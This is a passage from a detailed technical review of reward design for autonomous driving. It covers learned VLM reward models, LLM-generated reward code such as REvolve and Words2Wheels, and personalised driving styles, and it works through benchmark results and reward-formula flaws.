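Chen and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 samples from the NAVSIM test set. The table compares it with six general VLMs (2 to 8 billion parameters) not trained on the task, and with a plain 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same labels.

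| Measure | General VLMs | Plain trained model | Full reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, accuracy | 29.6–64.2% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| Drivable area, accuracy | 59.3–63.9% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Command following, accuracy | 63.8–80.1% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Legality, accuracy | 59.3–80.6% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Progress, average error | 0.55–0.62 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The training works, since a model with 1 billion parameters beats general models up to eight times its size. But the model is still wrong about collisions in roughly one case in five, and its error on progress is also large. In the van example, going round scores 1.0 for progress and waiting scores 0.7, a difference not much bigger than the model's average error.

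The model scores highest on command following, which it judges almost perfectly even without the written reasoning. This suggests that it can usually get the answer by comparing the trajectory's coordinates with an instruction such as "turn left". If so, the harder case that motivated the score, a missed exit where the road divides, must be rare in the test.

For legality, the reference answers come from Qwen3.5, and the paper's appendix doesn't mention people checking them. The 97.6% therefore measures how often the small model agrees with Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.5 labeled 90% of these trajectories correctly, the small model would be correct on between 87.6% and 92.4% of them. Nobody has published Qwen3.5's accuracy on these trajectories, so the small model's accuracy on actual traffic law is unknown.

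According to the appendix, relatively few training trajectories break either rule. If 5% of the test trajectories did, a model that called everything legal would score 95%. The share of violations a model catches would be more informative than its accuracy. The two best general models on legality, at 80.6% and 78.8%, are smaller versions of Qwen3.5. They may read traffic lights better than the others, or they may just make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers.

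### Using the scores as a reward

Chen and colleagues use the PDMS formula to combine the predicted scores, then train driving policies on the result. On NAVSIM, this raised the PDMS of a 2-billion-parameter policy from 80.8 to 82.2 and that of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 85.6 to 86.8. Training on the true rule-based PDMS raised them to 83.3 and 87.9, so the learned reward achieved a little over half of the gain from the rule-based one. The learned reward is useful where nobody has labelled the other road users, because the rules can't run without those labels.

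In another version, the rules supply PDMS and the model supplies only command following (CF) and legality (LG):

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG) / 16

In the van example, suppose the centre line is solid and both plans follow the command. Going round loses half of the legality score and gets 15/16, or 0.94. Waiting loses progress and gets 14.5/16, or 0.91. Going round still scores higher, but by much less than with a broken line, because the legality score has no exception for crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle.

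The same weights penalize running a red light surprisingly little. A plan that runs one but is otherwise perfect scores 14/16, or 0.875, the same as one that obeys the light but covers only 60% of the reference distance. EPDMS would give the first plan zero. This matters less often if the planner that sets the reference distance also stops at the light, because stopping then doesn't lower the progress score.

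The reward model did much worse at choosing a trajectory for a finished policy. The team had the driving model AdaThinkDrive produce four plans per scene and let the reward model pick one. Always picking the best of the four would have raised PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0, but the reward model's picks reached only 90.5. Its picks raised the progress score from 84.4 to 87.1 but were slightly less safe, with the collision score falling from 98.4 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision score from 95.2 to 94.1.

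The four plans come from the same good policy and probably differ only slightly, so an error of 0.23 in progress can easily change which one looks best. Picking the highest score also favours plans that the model overrates. In reinforcement learning, random errors partly cancel out over many samples, but the policy can learn to exploit consistent errors.

### Better driving scores and worse comfort

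The closed-loop test used Bench2Drive, a set of short routes in CARLA built around difficult situations. Its driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for infractions, and its success rate is the share of routes completed without serious infractions. The reward model had trained only on images of real streets, so it also had to handle simulated ones.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
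|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 14.5% | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| Learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| Rule-based reward | 55.0 | 25.0% | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Rules plus learned CF and LG | 57.1 | 27.2% | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The learned reward achieved about three quarters of the gain from the rules, a good result on unfamiliar images. Adding the two learned scores to the rules gave another 2.1 points, or about five more successes on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

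Comfort fell every time the driving score rose. The language models can't be the main cause, because the purely rule-based reward lowered comfort further than the learned one did. Part of the fall may come from the way Bench2Drive measures comfort. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the benchmark checks acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) in every frame, and a frame counts as comfortable only if all of them stay within limits based on ordinary human driving. Braking hard for a pedestrian breaks those limits, even though a car that never moves would meet them. *SimLingo* (2025) instead describes the measure as a comparison of averages over the whole route, so the definition isn't entirely settled.

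When comfort is scored frame by frame, getting stuck raises the score. Suppose a car drives for 20 seconds, stays within the comfort limits for half of that time, and then stands still for 60 seconds. Its comfort score is 70/80, or 87.5%. A car that drives the same way for the full 80 seconds scores 50%. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) tested eight driving models and found a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score. When comfort was measured over distance travelled instead of time, the correlation weakened to −0.42, which could be chance with so few models.

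If the policy got stuck less often after reinforcement learning, its comfort score would have fallen even if the ride felt the same. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the car stood still. Efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic at points along the route, barely changed. That is some reason to doubt that the original policy spent much more time stationary, but it doesn't rule it out, because a stuck car may never reach the next measuring point.

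The rewards also did little to keep the driving comfortable. All three include a comfort term, but almost every trajectory in the training data scores 1 on it, so the term barely rewards the policy for choosing a smoother plan. A model trained on those labels will probably predict 1 as well. On NAVSIM, the comfort score stayed at or near 100 throughout the training experiments, so the open-loop results gave no sign of what happened in CARLA.

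The term also scores one plan at a time. In closed-loop driving the car keeps replacing its plan, so the ride can be jerky even if each plan is smooth, for example when one plan is to pull out round the van and the next is to wait. EPDMS has a term for consistency between successive plans, but the team trained on the older PDMS, which doesn't.

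## Turning people's comments and rankings into reward code

An engineer can correct a reward written as a program by editing a line of code, which isn't possible with a neural reward model. A language model can write such a program from a description of the task and revise it when people comment on the driving, but a comment is usually consistent with more than one program.

### One complaint, two programs

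Suppose a car approaches the parked van at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and stops behind it, and the passenger says "it brakes too late". A language model might reason that late braking is hard braking, and add a penalty for any deceleration above 2 m/s²:

```
penalty = max(0, deceleration - 2.0)
```

It might also take "late" literally, and penalise the car whenever it is less than four seconds from an obstacle at its current speed and hasn't started to brake:

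```
penalty = 1.0 if time_to_obstacle < 4.0 and not braking else 0.0
```

Both programs fit the remark. The table shows how far from the van the car has to start braking to avoid a penalty, assuming it then brakes evenly until it stops.

| Speed | Hard-braking penalty | Late-braking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 6 m | 20 m |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 49 m | 56 m |
| 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) | 196 m | 112 m |

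At the speed where the passenger complained, the latest braking points under the two programs are only 7 metres apart, so repeating the same drive would hardly show which one the model had written. In slow traffic, the hard-braking program lets the car get within 6 metres of the van before it brakes, and the passenger would probably complain again. On a motorway, the late-braking program lets the car brake later than the other does, and a car that waits as long as allowed has to brake at 3.5 m/s².

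The two programs also differ in an emergency. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 14 m/s, the car has to brake at 4.9 m/s² for 2.9 seconds to stop in time. The hard-braking program deducts about 8 points for this, so unless the penalty for a collision is more than 8 points, the car gets a higher reward by hitting the child. The late-braking program deducts nothing once the car is braking. But it also deducts nothing if the car brakes lightly at 56 metres and then stops violently at the end, which is what the passenger disliked.

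### From video comparisons to code

One way to deal with this ambiguity is to train a car on each candidate program and let people judge the driving. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) did this in *REvolve*, using the AirSim driving simulator. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of the variables it could use, and it wrote 16 reward functions. They then trained a separate policy on each for 500,000 steps.

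In each round, ten people watched 20 pairs of videos each, lasting 30 to 40 seconds, and chose the better driving in each pair or called a tie. Over seven rounds this came to 1,400 comparisons, or about 27 hours of video. The team turned the choices into scores with the Elo system from chess. Every policy starts at 1500, and the expected result for policy A against policy B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

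where A and B are their ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry curve on a different scale. After each comparison, the winner gains 32 × (1 − its expected result) and the loser drops by the same amount. Between two new policies, the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 1600 that beats one rated 1500 gains only 11.5, because the formula already gave it a 64% chance. The policy's rating becomes the "fitness" of the program that trained it.

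Raters comment by ticking boxes for aspects of the driving that were satisfactory or needed work, such as lane keeping or smooth steering, and a template turns the ticks into text for GPT-4. This avoids most of the ambiguity of free-form comments, but a rater can't say "too close to the van". GPT-4 could hardly have acted on that remark anyway, because its variables include speed, steering, collisions, distance from the planned route and distance to the nearest object ahead, but not the space beside the car.

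GPT-4 then writes 16 new programs. On average, it makes half of them by changing one component of an existing program (mutation) and half by combining components from two programs (crossover). Programs with higher ratings are more likely to be chosen as parents. The prompt includes the parents' ratings, the raters' remarks and a record of how each component's value changed during training. The team keeps the programs in 13 groups that occasionally exchange members, which prevents one early success from taking over. A new program joins a group only if its fitness is at least the group's average.

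This differs from Eureka, an earlier method by Ma and colleagues, in which a language model writes several reward functions per round and modifies only the best one. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka can settle too early on a mediocre solution. The original Eureka also needs a hand-written measure of success, and anyone who could write a good one for driving could probably write the reward function too.

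In the paper's example of a mutation, raters were satisfied with everything except how smoothly the car steered. GPT-4 changed the smoothness component from e^(−s/0.1) to e^(−(s/0.1)²), where s is the standard deviation of the last four steering commands. Both formulas contain a tuning constant, taken as 1 here. According to GPT-4's explanation, the new version would penalize small corrections less and erratic steering more, which would push the car harder towards smooth driving.

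The first part is right. At s = 0.05, the component rises from 0.61 to 0.78, and at s = 0.2 it falls from 0.14 to 0.02. But a car that lowers s from 0.3 to 0.2 gained 0.09 under the old formula and gains only 0.02 under the new one. GPT-4's change weakens the incentive to improve for a car that steers very badly and strengthens it for one that already steers fairly well. Someone reading the explanation and the new line would need to know how the car currently steers to tell which effect applies.

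### How much the raters contributed

A new group of raters compared the best policy from each method with a human driver and with a policy trained on an expert's reward. The expert's reward was a weighted sum of terms for position, speed, distance to objects ahead and smooth steering, and the team had searched for the best weights. In the "Auto" versions, a hand-written formula replaces the raters' choices, and training statistics replace their comments.

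| Driving | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 |
| REvolve | 1575 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 |

By the Elo formula, raters would choose REvolve's driving 74% of the time against the expert-trained policy, 61% against Eureka and 57% against REvolve Auto. The human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve means very little, since a single comparison between two equally rated policies moves them 32 points apart.

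REvolve Auto closes about three quarters of the gap in ratings between the expert's reward and REvolve without using any raters. Scores on the hand-written formula, which checks speed, distance from the route and collisions, follow a similar pattern, with 0.84 for REvolve, 0.81 for REvolve Auto and 0.65 for the expert's reward. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying many programs, and a smaller part from people's judgements. REvolve scored higher even on the formula that REvolve Auto was trying to maximise, which is some evidence that those judgements helped, but the team ran each method only twice. One round of training took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so seven rounds took about two weeks.

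The team also shaped the result through the task description, which told GPT-4 to keep the car between 9 and 10.5 m/s, steer smoothly and stay near the centre of the road. The raters did not help set these requirements.

Hazra and colleagues tested the reward programs by using them to train new policies in two other simulated environments. In the one with heavier traffic, REvolve's car lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, compared with 99 for Eureka's and 71 for the car trained on the expert's reward. The human driver completed all 1,000. The team suspects that the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars, which no reward program could fix by itself. The hand-written formula gave REvolve's car 0.68 in this environment and the human 0.75, a small gap given that the human finished the drive and the car completed about an eighth of it.

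### Rewards built from statistics

Some systems use the same loop without any human judgement of the driving. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, gave a model the source code of the Highway-env simulator and a task description, trained policies on the rewards it wrote, and fed back results such as collision rates. They started with GPT-4 but found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, worked better and cost less. The first rewards were worse than the simulator's expert-written one, but after five rounds they were better, with an average success rate 22% higher across three traffic settings with 100 scenarios each. Success meant avoiding a collision for 40 decisions, so the test didn't measure whether people would have liked the driving.

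A figure in the paper shows one of the model's revisions. The old reward was the lowest of three scores, for avoiding a crash, for speed and for keeping to the right. The new one is a weighted average, with 60% for avoiding a crash and 20% for each of the others. For a car at a good speed two lanes left of the rightmost lane, this and a small change to the lane score raise the reward from 0.55 to 0.93, so the car loses much less reward by overtaking. A step in which the car crashes used to earn nothing and can now earn up to 0.4. The figure also labels one edit to the crash score as a fix for an illogical calculation, but in both versions the score is 1 without a crash and practically 0 after one.

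### From a spoken request to a reward

A person can also say how the car should drive before it has driven. *From Words to Wheels* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Words2Wheels, a system for following another car on a motorway that turns requests such as "I'm late. Hurry up!" into reward code. GPT-4o picks the three most relevant rewards from a database that stores each reward with a trained policy and statistics about its driving. If none has already served a similar request, GPT-4o writes new rewards based on the closest match, and the system trains policies on them. GPT-4o then chooses two statistics that seem relevant to the request, such as speed or the gap to the car in front, and uses them to judge which policy fits best.

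The person supplies only the direction of the change. A late passenger can ask to go faster, but the size of the change depends on GPT-4o, the rewards in the database and statistics from ordinary traffic.

Ten volunteers with driving licences compared the results with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car. Over 1,000 comparisons, they judged that Words2Wheels fitted the request better in 72% and the standard model in 9%, and called the rest even. This shows that the system usually changes the driving in the right direction. The test was fairly easy, though, because the standard model doesn't respond to requests. Words2Wheels also missed things that its two chosen statistics didn't cover. When asked to drive aggressively, it went faster and accelerated harder but left more time between itself and the car in front, the opposite of what most people would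 expect.

The team also reviewed GPT-4o's work on 40 requests. They judged the new reward sensible for 9 of 10 direct requests ("Drive aggressively"), 8 of 10 strong hints ("You are braking too harsh") and 17 of 20 mild hints ("I am going to be late").

GPT-4o misread the remark "You are allowing a large gap with the vehicle in front." A passenger who says this probably wants the car to follow more closely, but the sentence doesn't contain a request, and a nervous passenger could mean it as praise. In a real car, tone of voice would show which the passenger meant, but a transcript leaves it out.

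Another recurring error was that GPT-4o sometimes interpreted negative values in ways people would not expect. Braking counts as negative acceleration, so braking at −4 m/s² is harsher than braking at −2 m/s², even though −4 is the lower number. For a complaint about harsh braking, this mistake could reverse the reward.

### What readers of the code can miss

Hazra and colleagues argue that readable rewards suit safety-critical uses such as driving better than neural reward models do. Words2Wheels gives this some support, since its researchers rejected six of the 40 rewards just by reading them. But reading may not reveal how the lines of a program work together, and REvolve's own best program is a good example of this.

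The paper prints that program in full. The program sets a penalty of 100 for a collision and 10 for driving below 4.5 m/s. It gives up to 1 point for staying near the centre of the road, up to 0.5 for steady steering and up to 2 for speed. The last step limits the total to between −1 and 1. Comments in the code explain each part's purpose, and all of them sound reasonable.

The speed component is

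2 / (1 + e^(score/0.5))

where the score is 1 at the ideal speed of 9.75 m/s and −1 anywhere outside the target range of 9 to 10.5 m/s. At the ideal speed this comes to 0.24, and outside the range to 1.76. As printed, the program therefore gives the car more for missing the target speed than for hitting it.

This function normally has a minus sign in front of the score, but the printed version lacks one, possibly by mistake. With the minus sign, the car gets at least 1.5 points for speed anywhere in the target range. But the total is capped at 1, so within that range the car earns nothing extra for steering smoothly or staying near the centre of the road. Without the minus sign, the same happens at every speed outside the range that is above 4.5 m/s. Either way, two of the qualities that raters could tick boxes for stop affecting the total at some speeds, and a reader can't see this from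 any single line of the program.

The limit also makes the two penalties equal, since −100 and −10 both become −1. A collision ends the run, so the car loses that point only once, whereas a car waiting behind the van loses a point at every step. The team's training setup counts each step 1% less than the one before. If the run continues while the car waits, waiting more than about 70 steps scores worse than driving into the van immediately, even if the road is clear afterwards. This figure is calculated from the printed code, and the trained car may never have had to wait that long.

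REvolve Auto's best program has similar faults. It gives the same reward, −1, for a collision as for slow driving. When nothing is within 20 metres ahead, the clear-road component alone brings the reward to its limit of 1, so the other components make no difference as long as the car drives at 4.5 m/s or more. The policy trained with this reward still scored 0.81 on the hand-written formula. The printed program may differ from the one the team ran, or the car may have learned from other parts of the setup, such as runs ending when it broke the speed limits.

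Finding these faults takes only a calculator, which is an advantage over a neural reward model. But it requires working out the total reward in many situations, as in the braking table, not just checking that each line makes sense. REvolve's design also suggests that reading the code isn't enough, because REvolve had to train a policy on every program to find out which ones produced good driving.

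Reward code is even harder to review when it changes during training. In *LearningFlow* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models rewrite the reward at intervals while a single policy learns to overtake and merge in CARLA. The models use success, collision and timeout rates and the values of the reward's components, but no human ratings. They also choose the traffic for each stage, starting with an empty road. The code is as readable as REvolve's, but an engineer who reads only the last reward won't see the earlier versions that also shaped the policy's driving.

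## Whose preferences the reward represents

A reward program can be free of mistakes and still represent the wrong person's preferences. When a car passes a parked van, at least four parties have a stake in how it does so. The driver whose recordings trained the car may have liked to squeeze through early, while the passenger may be nervous and prefer to wait. An oncoming cyclist wants her lane clear. Whoever wrote the rating guideline or the prompt also had their own idea of good driving. Most reward methods combine all these preferences into one number.

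### An average that suits nobody

Suppose half of all drivers want to follow the car ahead at a gap of 1.0 second and the other half want 2.5 seconds. An engineer penalises the car by the squared difference between its gap and the gap each person wants. The average penalty at a gap of g seconds is

½(g − 1.0)² + ½(g − 2.5)²

If half the drivers want a following gap of 1.0 second and half want 2.5 seconds, the mean squared error is lowest at 1.75 seconds, where it is 0.56, compared with 1.13 at either preferred gap. At 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), the car would follow at 49 metres, although half the drivers wanted 28 metres and half wanted 70. If people can tolerate an error of 0.3 seconds, the 1.75-second gap satisfies nobody, whereas a gap of 1.0 or 2.5 seconds would satisfy half of them.

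The choice of error penalty affects how much a minority's preference counts. Suppose 60% of drivers want a following gap of 1.0 seconds and 40% want 2.5 seconds. Minimizing squared error gives the mean, 1.6 seconds, which is a compromise. Minimizing absolute error gives the median, 1.0 seconds, which is the majority's preference, so the minority has no influence.

Asking people to compare gaps doesn't solve the problem. Their choices split evenly when both gaps are between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, so the Bradley–Terry model gives every gap in that range the same score, and the comparisons don't change the gap the car keeps.

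Real ratings can show a similar pattern. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, built a car that drives in a conservative, neutral or aggressive style on request. Five evaluators watched clips and scored them from 0 to 10. These are their scores for overtaking, with averages added:

| Style | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 9.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 8.14 |
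| Neutral | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.44 |
| Aggressive | 7.4 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 8.26 |

The neutral style has the highest average score, but only one of the five evaluators scored it highest. Each evaluator's ranking of the styles was the same across all four kinds of scenario and all three driving models tested, so the disagreement isn't about a particular clip.

The scores only partly measure taste, because the evaluators had to consider how well the driving followed the instruction as well as its efficiency, comfort and safety. But two evaluators always scored the conservative clips highest and two others always scored the aggressive ones highest, which would be unlikely if they had judged only how well the driving followed the instruction. A test set like *DriveCritic*'s, where one person judged every pair, can't reveal this kind of disagreement.

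### The same person in a different seat

Giving each person a separate reward avoids averaging preferences across people. The obvious source for that reward is the person's own driving, but using it assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption that people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. Fifteen students each drove a simulated 9.6-mile route and returned later to ride as a passenger on parts of it. The car drove in the participant's own style, another participant's style, an aggressive style and a defensive style. The team changed the scenery and the order of events so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving. They measured how defensive each style was from features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

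Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs, but that belief had little relation to how they actually drove. The study tested a small group of young people in front of a classroom projector, which can't convey how hard braking feels. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a similar result from a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, most of whom wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving.

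By contrast, *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) describes earlier studies as agreeing that a car that mimics its user's style improves comfort and other parts of the experience, though few had examined whether the benefit varies with trust or the weather. The two sets of findings may be compatible if people like a style that feels like their own. But a reward based on someone's driving log would still reflect how they actually drive rather than how they think they drive. Basu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations aren't enough, since people may be unable to demonstrate the style they want.

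### Thirty drivers and their questionnaires

*Drive My Way* is one of the most developed attempts to adapt a vehicle's driving style to each person. The team, mostly at the University of California, Riverside, recruited 30 drivers. Each filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The scenarios included overtaking, merging and reacting to pedestrians.

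The system represents each driver by an embedding, which one network computes from the questionnaire. Another network computes an embedding from a short stretch of driving. Training pulls the two together when they come from the same person and pushes them apart otherwise, with the loss

−log( e^(s(own)/τ) / Σ e^(s(j)/τ) )

where s(own) is the cosine similarity between the driving and that driver's questionnaire, and the sum runs over every driver's questionnaire. The constant τ controls how strongly small differences count. With two drivers, similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, and τ = 0.1, the network gives the right driver a probability of 95%.

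The finished car's driving style depends only on the questionnaire, so the car can adopt a style for someone whose driving it has never recorded. But that style comes from the people in the training set whose answers were most similar. If the young commuters in the study drove fast, a cautious young commuter may get a car that drives fast.

The team fine-tunes the policy with GRPO so that it learns long-term habits. The reward is higher the closer the car's action is to what the driver did in that situation. The team also shows the policy the questionnaire of the least similar driver and rescales the recorded action to suit that person. The published formula for this seems to invert the ratio. If the recorded driver uses 0.6 of full throttle on average and the other driver uses 0.3, then where the first pressed 0.5, a sensible target for the second would be 0.25. The formula multiplies 0.5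 by 0.6/0.3 and gives 1.0, which is full throttle. This is probably a misprint, because the trained car generally imitates the right kind of driver.

To check this, Wang and colleagues grouped drivers by their logs and tested whether the car's driving fell into the right group. It did on 11 of 12 routes for each of two drivers from the training set, and on 10 of 12 for two new drivers. An earlier method that sets only a preference for speed or comfort got between three and seven routes right. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the car's driving was to the driver's own, and the average ratings for these four drivers were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10.

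Both tests measure resemblance. The 30 drivers were not asked in either test whether they would want to ride in the car, and the results of Basu and colleagues give some reason to think many would have chosen a calmer ride.

### "I'm late for work"

A passenger can also make a request. *Words2Wheels* turned requests into code, whereas *Drive My Way* turns them into settings for a fixed formula:

R = w_s · safety + w_e · efficiency + w_c · comfort

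The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is above a limit and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term is 1 at a preferred speed and falls as the car's speed moves away from it. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The weights, the limits and the preferred speed depend on the request.

The researchers wrote nine requests for each scenario, covering three styles at three levels of directness. GPT-5 received each request labeled with its style, along with a description of the scenario, and proposed the numbers. The researchers capped the numbers for each style, and experts revised the results. The label already indicated that someone who is late wants to hurry, so GPT-5 had to decide only how much risk and discomfort hurrying justifies, and no passenger supplied that information.

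Safety is one of three weighted terms in the reward, so it doesn't act as a firm limit. The paper doesn't list GPT-5's numbers, but suppose an aggressive request produces weights of 0.2 for safety, 0.6 for efficiency and 0.2 for comfort, and driving 5 m/s too slowly lowers the efficiency term to 0.37. Driving that slowly then reduces the reward by 0.38, while breaking the time-to-collision limit reduces it by 0.2, so the car gets a higher reward by breaking the limit. With the team's fixed weights of 0.35 for safety and 0.35 for efficiency, driving slowly reduces the reward by 0.22 and breaking the limit reduces it by 0.35. Aggressive requests also lower the time-to-collision limit itself.

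The table compares the system on Bench2Drive with a version that keeps the weights fixed and changes only the limits.

| Request | Success rate, fixed weights | Success rate, adapted weights | Speed, fixed weights | Speed, adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 71.05% | 71.56% | 7.75 m/s | 6.18 m/s |
| Neutral | 70.63% | 70.95% | 7.66 m/s | 6.34 m/s |
| Aggressive | 70.97% | 67.36% | 7.86 m/s | 7.72 m/s |

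Adapting the weights makes the styles much more distinct, mostly by slowing the car down for the two non-aggressive requests. The aggressive car accelerates harder than the fixed-weight versions but is no faster on average. It succeeds about 4 percentage points less often than the conservative car, which is roughly nine of the benchmark's 220 routes. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance could explain this gap.

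A request also adds to the driver's existing style, though the effects of the two don't always compound. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive request lowered one fast driver's driving score from 95 to 84 but another's by only 1 point. It lowered the scores of two cautious drivers by about 2 points.

### Aggressive driving learned from takeovers

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a method that learns a group's driving style instead of an individual's. TrajHF comes from the Chinese car maker Li Auto and several research institutes. The paper describes no language model in the method.

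The team first tried labelling driving styles by hand but found it too slow, so they sorted takeovers into six classes, such as "too conservative" and "too aggressive". They used these takeovers to define rules or train models that find scenes where style matters. They then used further rules to mark when the driver began to act, such as by changing speed or direction, and inspectors checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips, all showing aggressive driving.

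The paper frames the problem as people ranking trajectories, but its reward instead measures how far a plan is from the human's path, giving equal weight to the average distance and the distance at the end. The model samples eight plans per scene, and GRPO makes the closer ones more likely. Human judgement enters through the selection of clips in the dataset, which depends on when drivers took over. Drivers who were content to wait behind a cyclist had no reason to take over, so they have little influence on what the car learns.

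Five professional annotators then compared plans from before and after this training on 199 scenes and judged which better fitted the aggressive style. They rated the trained model as good as or better than the original in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for a model that only imitated the same clips. Both figures count ties as successes. If the annotators had rated half the trained model's comparisons as ties, it and the original would each have won a quarter. The team also picked scenes where the original model departed most from the expected style, which favours any model trained to be more aggressive.

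In one of the paper's examples, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are in the car's lane, and another vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane. The original model plans to stay behind the people, while the trained model plans to go round them through the opposite lane, which Li and colleagues describe as more aggressive and efficient. They don't report how often the trained model's plans would have caused a collision. Their main safety result, a PDMS of 94.0 on NAVSIM, comes from a version that was trained without the company's data and filters 100 candidate plans. For the more aggressive model, the paper reports only how far its plans were from recorded paths, how varied they were and how annotators voted. A second training term keeps this model near its original behaviour, but the term has a weight of only 0.001 and contains no safety rule.

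### Styles without drivers

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 recorded scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative. One label comes from rules about the car's motion. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, driving counts as aggressive if the speed or acceleration passes a threshold, and as conservative if the average speed is very low, such as below 2 m/s. The other label comes from Video-LLaMA3, a VLM that the team trained further on questions about driving. It answers questions about the video, such as whether the car seems cautious given what the pedestrians are doing.

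A scene counts as aggressive if either source labels it aggressive, but as conservative only if both label it conservative. All other scenes count as normal. Hao and colleagues chose this rule because the VLM tended to confuse conservative with normal driving in slow traffic. People reviewed the borderline cases. The rule affects how common each style appears to be. If each source independently labeled 10% of scenes aggressive and 10% conservative, 19% would end up aggressive and 1% conservative. In the actual lane-changing scenes, 32.4% are labeled aggressive and 12.7% conservative.

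*StyleVLA* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about how well VLMs handle driving style. In its tests, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 16% of the time at producing trajectories in styles such as "sporty" and "comfort", compared with 39% for a small model trained on the task. Recognising a style may be easier than producing one, and newer models may do better at both.

*StyleDrive* labels individual scenes rather than drivers, so the same driver can be labeled aggressive in one clip and conservative in the next. No driver stated a preference. The thresholds come from how the recorded drivers behaved overall, so "normal" means common. The recordings come from the United States and Singapore, and if traffic is slower in one country, its ordinary drivers will more often look conservative by a shared standard. Hao and colleagues don't compare the two countries. Li and colleagues include regional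 norms in what people prefer, but their dataset doesn't separate regions either.

Hao and colleagues give the style labels to driving models as an extra input during imitation, not as a reward. For the best model, this raised a style-aware version of PDMS from 79.3 to 84.1 and cut the average distance from the human path from 1.17 to 1.00 metres. Part of the improvement may come from labels such as "aggressive" revealing some of what the model has to predict, since they depend on how fast the human drove in the clip, apparently including the seconds to be predicted.

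The style-aware score also defines progress by the recorded driver. It is

max(1 − 1.2 · ((distance − human's distance) / R)², 0)

where R is between 3 and 7 metres, depending on how far the human went. In the van example, a human who goes round covers 30 metres, which makes R equal to 6. A plan that waits covers 21 metres and scores 0 for progress instead of 0.7. Its total falls to 0.58, while going round scores 1.0. If the human waited, the ranking reverses, as it did under the EPDMS filter.

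The most useful test in *StyleDrive* has the model drive every scene in the same style. With the aggressive setting, the model lost 2.62 points out of 100 on the collision score, compared with 1.77 for the conservative setting, and it also did worse on time to collision. The conservative setting scored 83.9 overall, 0.2 below the model that received the recorded style for each scene. By this measure, knowing the style adds very little over always driving conservatively, though the score doesn't penalise a ride for being too safe or too smooth.

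### The people outside the car

The case for personal driving styles is that people's preferences differ. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2022) describes preferences that depend on the scenario and on how much someone trusts the car. According to *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, a car that doesn't drive the way its user expects could lower trust and slow adoption. If automated cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, slower adoption would also mean more harm from crashes.

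The argument against rewarding a preference for short gaps is that it puts other people at risk. When two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, the one behind hits the one in front if its driver's reaction time is longer than the gap, so a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react will crash at a gap of 1.0 second. An automated car may react faster, which is a fair argument for allowing it a shorter gap. But the driver in front can see only that a car is 28 metres behind at motorway speed, and neither supplied the driving data nor asked for the short gap.

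Comfort and risk to others need different treatment, and existing systems separate them only partly. Hao and colleagues score collisions and drivable area the same way for every style, but set the minimum time to collision at 0.8 seconds for aggressive driving, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. A plan with a predicted collision 0.9 seconds away therefore passes if the style is aggressive and fails otherwise, although the danger to the other car is the same. *Drive My Way* loosens the same kind of limit when the passenger is in a hurry.

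Regulators have already faced this conflict. Shepardson (2025) reported in October that NHTSA was asking Tesla about a driving mode called "Mad Max", after social media posts claimed that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. The agency said that the person behind the wheel remains fully responsible for the driving, which determines who is accountable for a crash but gives the people around the car no say in the mode.

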